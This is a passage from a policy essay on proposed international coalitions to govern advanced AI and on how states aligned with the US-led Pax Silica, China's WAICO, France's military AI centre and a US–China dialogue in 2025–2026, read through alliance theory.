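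Bostrom thinks shares might make rivals' own projects less urgent, and might be enough to persuade rivals to abandon them if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous. He does not claim that shares would persuade them today. In the version with several companies, governments would not hinder competitors. A rival would have less to oppose because nobody would ask it to stop training, but for the same reason, that version would do little to prevent a rogue AI from emerging in the rival's own data centres.

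### Putting the rival in charge too

Scher and colleagues would give China an equal place from the start. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and both would stop advancing their AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead as a result. China would therefore have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power and, by Powell's reasoning, less reason to attack. It might still object to inspectors having continuous physical access to its chips. Existing AI would also stay in use, so any American advantage in current systems could last as long as the ban.

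MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to past alliances between rivals who faced an urgent common threat, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. These cases fit Walt's theory well, but in nearly all of them the enemy had already attacked somebody. Churchill allied with the Soviet Union after Hitler invaded it, and Japan had held Manchuria for years by the time the Chinese factions stopped fighting each other.

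MIRI acknowledges that the threat from superintelligence is less clear than these threats, but hopes governments will recognise it in time. Smaller accidents with rogue agents might persuade them. If the first convincing evidence is a superintelligence that nobody can control, it will come too late for a coalition.

The Chinese example also suggests that such alliances can break down before the shared threat has passed. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, more than four years before Japan surrendered. MIRI intends the halt to last only until people know how to develop superintelligence safely. The United States and China might well disagree about when that point had been reached, especially if one was better prepared to restart.

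Opposition would more likely come from other states with AI industries, such as France or India, which might resent two powers deciding what everyone else could build. Scher and colleagues say the council could admit other influential states. Their plan calls for sanctions against countries that refuse to join and, if necessary, disruption of those countries' projects. A reader replying to *The Coalition* on the forum LessWrong suggested that each power could promise its own allies a share of the benefits of AGI and protection against the other camp's AI. This might win the allies over, but it would divide the coalition into the two blocs it was meant to replace.

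### Starting without either power

The European-led coalition would begin without the United States or China. Its members would combine their positions in the chip supply chain and use them to bargain for access to frontier AI. This would appeal to middle powers that want to hedge, because they would depend less on either country.

The coalition would have a strong executive, modelled on the body that ran the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s, but a minority of members could shut down its data centres. The essay suggests a threshold of around 30%, so that no single state could abuse this power. It also suggests that the coalition could begin with just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. If those three had equal votes, each would have a third of the total, enough to shut down the data centres alone.

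The pressure on outsiders would cause more trouble. France and Britain would announce in advance that AI development beyond certain points, outside a cooperative framework, threatened their security, but they would leave the exact limits vague. They could respond with market restrictions, cyberattacks, sabotage or, as a last resort, conventional missile strikes on data centres.

The author calls this a warning, not a threat, because Europe would be trying to protect itself rather than extract a gain, and would address the warning to every country alike. By the distinction Drexler takes from Schelling, it is still a threat, since a European government would have to decide to launch the missiles. The American government would probably see it as a threat too. It might move its data centres underground, spread out its training or build up its own forces. The coalition, founded to end the race,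 would then have given the United States another reason to compete.

The paper responds to the fear of nuclear retaliation by pointing out that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, and that France could retaliate if the United States used nuclear weapons. Ukraine is a weak comparison because it was already at war with Russia and was not trying to persuade Russia to join an organisation. France depends on NATO, and a French strike on an American data centre would be an attack on an ally.

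The author also warns that a coalition with a strong lead "could backfire badly", because it might stop seeking cooperation and press its advantage. China or another state could respond with sabotage or war. The European founders would have no such lead at first, but they could gain one if the United States joined and China stayed out. If broad cooperation fails, the author's second-best option is an American-led democratic alliance that pauses when AI begins to automate AI research. China would have to decide whether to trust the alliance to pause before it could see whether it had.

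## How states have responded to the AI coalitions formed so far

No government has yet offered shared AI defence to every state. But by the end of 2026 states could join three new international AI bodies: an American-led group that protects supply chains, a French-led military centre and a Chinese-led organisation for cooperation. The United States and China had also agreed to talk directly about advanced AI. Each arrangement includes part of what an open coalition would do, and governments' choices about them are the first real evidence of how states align over AI.

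### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the first summit without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, but joined later.

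The group grew quickly. At its second summit, in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said it had 24 members, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. By August ITIF counted 25. A larger group of 35 signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity", and some press reports wrongly count all 35 as members. Signatories of that statement commit to very little, agreeing only to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

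Pax Silica gives its members investment opportunities and help with trade, not shared AI defence, and its founding declaration is not binding. The United States has pledged $50 million for Pax Pass, a system to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. This is enough to buy about 1,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 2025 prices. The National reported that Helberg told the summit governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. A coalition against rogue agents, however, would have to restrict its members' AI companies.

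The group is also not open to the rival power. Its founders agreed to keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern", although the State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI and chip* (2025). In this respect it is closer to NATO than to Intelsat, which the Soviet Union could have joined.

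### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed to jointly protect the technology that AI supply chains depend on, which they want to keep from "hostile actors", and the infrastructure those supply chains use, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience.

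That working group could eventually organise something like shared defence, since the signatories affirmed that each one's security "is strengthened by the vigilance of all". So far it is only a proposal. And the declaration is about protecting what goes into AI, whereas the coalition in the earlier examples would use AI to protect hospitals and power grids.

The ten signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. No European Union member signed on the day. Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether they did. The delay may mean only that European governments take longer to approve such texts.

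The two Gulf states had clear commercial reasons to sign. On the same day, the American Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) describes the rule, though its publisher, The Epoch Times, is very hostile to the Chinese government. A country that wants to fill its data centres with American chips has good reason to be present when officials discuss how to enforce such rules.

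The Emirates had already tried to influence them. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the Emirates proposed a system to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. This looks like what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit, in which the Emirates offer the lead state more information in the hope of getting more chips.

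### France's military AI centre

On 12 November, France announced an International Center for AI in Defence in Rennes. At the centre's first conference a week later, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden said they intended to join. The French defence ministry said the centre remained open to other "like-minded nations", according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026).

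The centre is further from shared AI defence than its name suggests. *France leads NATO's AI race, leaving Poland behind* (2026), from the Polish defence news site Defence24, reports that it will start with at least 34 staff, 17 of them French. They will write common standards, collect lessons from military operations and assess how reliable AI systems are. They will not develop combat algorithms or make equipment, so members will get advice on using military AI but not the systems themselves. The reliability work could still matter to a future coalition, because governments that can test the lead state's systems themselves need not rely entirely on its word.

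Poland's decision to take part is the most interesting of the four, because in June 2026 it had planned to compete to host a NATO centre for AI. France also wanted to host one. NATO had suspended the creation of new centres while it reviewed its policy, but France went ahead without waiting, and by October it had won British and German support. Poland could have held out for a centre of its own, but it would have had fewer possible partners each month, much like the last opponents in the worked example.

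The ministry's statement gave the centre's aim as speeding up "AI readiness in support of operations", and France still wants NATO to accredit the centre. Some observers will see it as an attempt to rely less on the United States, which may be part of France's thinking. The four states have promised very little. Formal commitments are due in March 2027, and the participants have yet to draft the founding texts.

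### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built the largest of the three bodies by formal membership. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed it. The only full list of members in the coverage comes from a weak source, *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published by Supercar Blondie, a website known mainly for covering cars. The list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, four Central Asian states and eight other countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It also includes Belarus, Cambodia and Myanmar, which Motin counts among the states that bandwagoned with China or Russia.

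The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that WAICO's members want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the call of the Global South, mainly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and said that every nation needed "a seat at the table". His presence probably helped China to present WAICO as a global body rather than a Chinese bloc.

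Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to WAICO's other 28 members, each would get about 36 a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not stop a cyberattack, and the aims Xinhua reported do not include supplying members with defensive AI.

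WAICO started with more than three times as many members as Intersputnik, the Soviet answer to Intelsat. But joining either body required little of its members, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of what WAICO's members would do for China. Russia may well see WAICO as a way to resist American dominance, while Lesotho more likely joined for the training. Calling both decisions balancing would ignore this difference in motive, which is the mistake Brooks and Wohlforth saw in the idea of soft balancing.

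### China's objections to Pax Silica

Chinese officials have objected to Pax Silica mainly on the ground that it excludes countries. Tseng reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after it was signed, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings". Her colleague Lin Jian had made a similar point in July, on the day the WAICO agreement was signed, when he opposed "technological blockade" as well as ideological lines (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026).

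State media use harsher language. Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* quotes the Chinese trade expert Li Yong, who accuses Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market and cut China off from resources and hardware.

China might not object less to an open coalition, since the Soviet Union attacked the Baruch Plan and the Marshall Plan even though both were open to it. Chinese complaints about exclusion are also aimed at undecided governments, many of which have their own reasons to resent being left out. An open coalition would still take away China's easiest argument, and Chinese officials would have to explain why they objected to the terms, as Gromyko did in 1946.

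### The US–China dialogue

The two powers have also begun to deal with each other directly. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Axios reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on what the American government calls "super intelligence". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

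This is the only one of the four arrangements that includes both the likely lead state and its likely rival. A channel for incidents could be valuable if a rogue agent spread from one country's data centres to the other's, because each government might otherwise suspect an attack. It also requires far less trust than letting in foreign inspectors. Rivals can accept a limited connection like this, as they did with the satellite hotline, without being ready for closer cooperation.

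The dialogue may make America's partners nervous. On 15 November the San Francisco signatories promised to protect technology from "hostile actors", and four days later Trump was due to meet Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. When reporters asked about the passages on the United Nations and the International Criminal Court in the three governments' joint declaration, the European Commission's spokesman avoided commenting on the substance, according to Dnews' *Η πρώτη αντίδραση της Κομισιόν για την κοινή διακήρυξη*, a Greek report. The fear of abandonment that Snyder describes applies here, because a government that has annoyed China by joining an American group does not want Washington to settle with China without it.

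### What counts as hedging

Hedging became a popular term in studies of Southeast Asia, where many governments trade heavily with China and value American military power. The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik compares hedging to buying insurance. A state that cannot tell which power will prevail, or how either will behave, avoids taking sides and adopts policies that offset one another, so that it has a fallback if one relationship goes wrong.

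In a 2015 article, Darren Lim and Zack Cooper objected that writers used the word "hedging" too loosely. A country that trades with China and buys American weapons may be giving up nothing, and nearly every government does something similar. They defined hedging as leaving the great powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests. A state that does this keeps some autonomy but gives up some of the protection that a firmer alignment would bring. Alexander Korolev argued in 2019 that smaller states have less room to hedge as rivalry between the great powers intensifies.

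The difference between the two definitions of hedging matters for AI because a state risks or gives up very little by signing two declarations. A state that joins both an American group and a Chinese one is hedging by Kuik's definition, but by Lim and Cooper's we would first want to know what it had risked or given up.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

Only Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed the first on 25 June and the second three weeks later. The British defence think tank RUSI argues in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* that the country needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and opened his speech in Mandarin. In October he praised an accord on superintelligence signed in Washington and suggested it could become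 the basis for a United Nations treaty, according to Qazinform's *President Tokayev suggests CICA states jointly shape Asia's digital future*.

The American government then considered barring such double membership. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, which Stanciuc (2026) discusses in *Pax Silica*. In the draft, officials wrote that Pax Silica membership could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether its wording would change.

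Kazakhstan had apparently not chosen by November, when Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, still described it as having two partnerships. It can bargain because it holds large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, and the United States wants sources outside China. But it borders both China and Russia. On Walt's theory, if it met a US demand to leave WAICO, it would offend its two most dangerous neighbours in return for investment, with no American promise to defend it.

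In 1947 the Soviet Union made Czechoslovakia choose, and the United States could present its own offer as open to everyone. If Washington sends this letter, the roles will be partly reversed, because Washington would be forcing the choice and China could look generous simply by letting its members belong to both coalitions. Before making such a demand, a coalition should be fairly sure that uncommitted states want its services more than good relations with the rival.

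### Joining, hedging or balancing?

Only one country is in both Pax Silica, which has 24 or so members, and WAICO, which has 29. If the members of each group had been drawn at random from the world's 195 countries, we would expect three or four to be in both, and the chance of one or none would be slightly less than one in ten. The low overlap is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that governments see the groups as alternatives. Existing alliances, regional ties and who was invited could easily explain it.

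More than a hundred countries had joined neither group, even counting the European Union's signature for all its members. Some may be hedging in Lim and Cooper's sense, by leaving both powers unsure which side they would take, while others have probably not thought much about joining.

Membership lists also miss most of the hedging by states that have joined only one side. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, but both also belong to BRICS, a group of large developing countries that includes China and Russia. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica, which encourages coordinated export controls, but it strongly opposes the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict what the Dutch company ASML can sell to Chinese chipmakers, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The Dutch government's opposition may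 have little to do with China's power, since ASML would lose revenue under the bill, but it still preserves a valuable relationship with China.

European governments are also hedging against the United States. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and described this as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty" (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). In early December, eight large European companies agreed at a conference in Paris to work on chip design, data centres and AI models, with the stated aim of depending less on both the United States and China. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the conference that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

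The leaders of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, France, Finland and Croatia signed the Paris pledge, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Helberg had expected the first three countries to sign the San Francisco Declaration two weeks earlier. Signing both would be consistent, because these governments, like Poland when it buys South Korean weapons, want American help and are preparing for the day it becomes unreliable. If the Paris projects grow, they will be a mild form of internal balancing, as Ariane was. The other projects presented at the conference were worth a little over €3 billion in total, which is small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier.

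So far, uncommitted states have often joined AI coalitions, sometimes hedged and very rarely balanced. Waltz would have expected more resistance to the country with the strongest AI. His defenders could fairly reply that no state has yet had to make an important decision.

It also gives almost no evidence of whether fear of rogue agents would bring states together. Kazakhstan's government cited investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing when it joined Pax Silica, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The European Commission stressed secure supply chains and business opportunities. These reasons fit Schweller's account of states that align for gain. Neither case clearly matches that of Country A, which joined because it feared rogue agents.

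### Two readings of the same signatures

These memberships may show very little, because a government that signs a non-binding declaration gives up almost nothing, unlike the country in the worked example. It will therefore sign for a small benefit or just to avoid seeming unfriendly. *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), published in June by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, described Pax Silica as resting so far on declarations of principle. Membership did not even exempt Britain and Japan when the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models that month.

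On the other reading, early membership matters because it leads to later dependence. A country whose data centres run on American chips, with American tracking, will find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones. Its engineers will know one set of tools and its companies will have contracts with one group of suppliers. WAICO's training places could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, if officials go home familiar with Chinese models. Early members can also write rules that shape an organisation for years, as Intelsat's founders did, which is presumably why the Emirates wanted to help write Pax Silica's.

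Evidence of four kinds would help to decide between the readings.

| Evidence | Signatures mean little if | Early membership matters if | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Members contribute almost nothing | Members pay for shared systems from their own budgets | The United States has pledged $50 million for Pax Pass; China has promised training places |
| Shared data | Members keep their networks and chip records to themselves | They let partners see where chips are or what threatens their networks | The Emirates has proposed a system for verifying chips |
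| Exclusive commitments | States belong to both groups without penalty | States leave one group to stay in the other | Kazakhstan belongs to both; Washington has drafted a letter against it |
| Costly rules | Members ignore or resist export controls | Members give up sales to the rival | The Netherlands opposes new limits on ASML's sales to China |

Most of this record supports the first reading, though all three bodies are at most just over a year old. The second reading is more plausible for the Gulf states than for most others, because hosting a data centre full of American chips is a commitment even without a treaty.

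Money is the easiest of these signals to observe, but it can mislead, because a lead state that pays for everything learns nothing about its partners' loyalty. Shared data would be more informative, because a government that lets a foreign power see its network alarms has accepted a real risk. It would have to accept that risk to use the coalition's cyber defence. Exclusive commitments are harder to interpret. If Kazakhstan left WAICO after receiving the American letter, it might have decided that Pax Silica was worth more, or it might have feared losing its investment. Outside observers could not tell Country A from Country B in this case either.

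The French centre will provide a small test in March 2027, when the four governments have to act on their intentions by committing staff and money. Poland will have both joined and hedged if it sends officers to Rennes while still seeking a NATO centre of its own.
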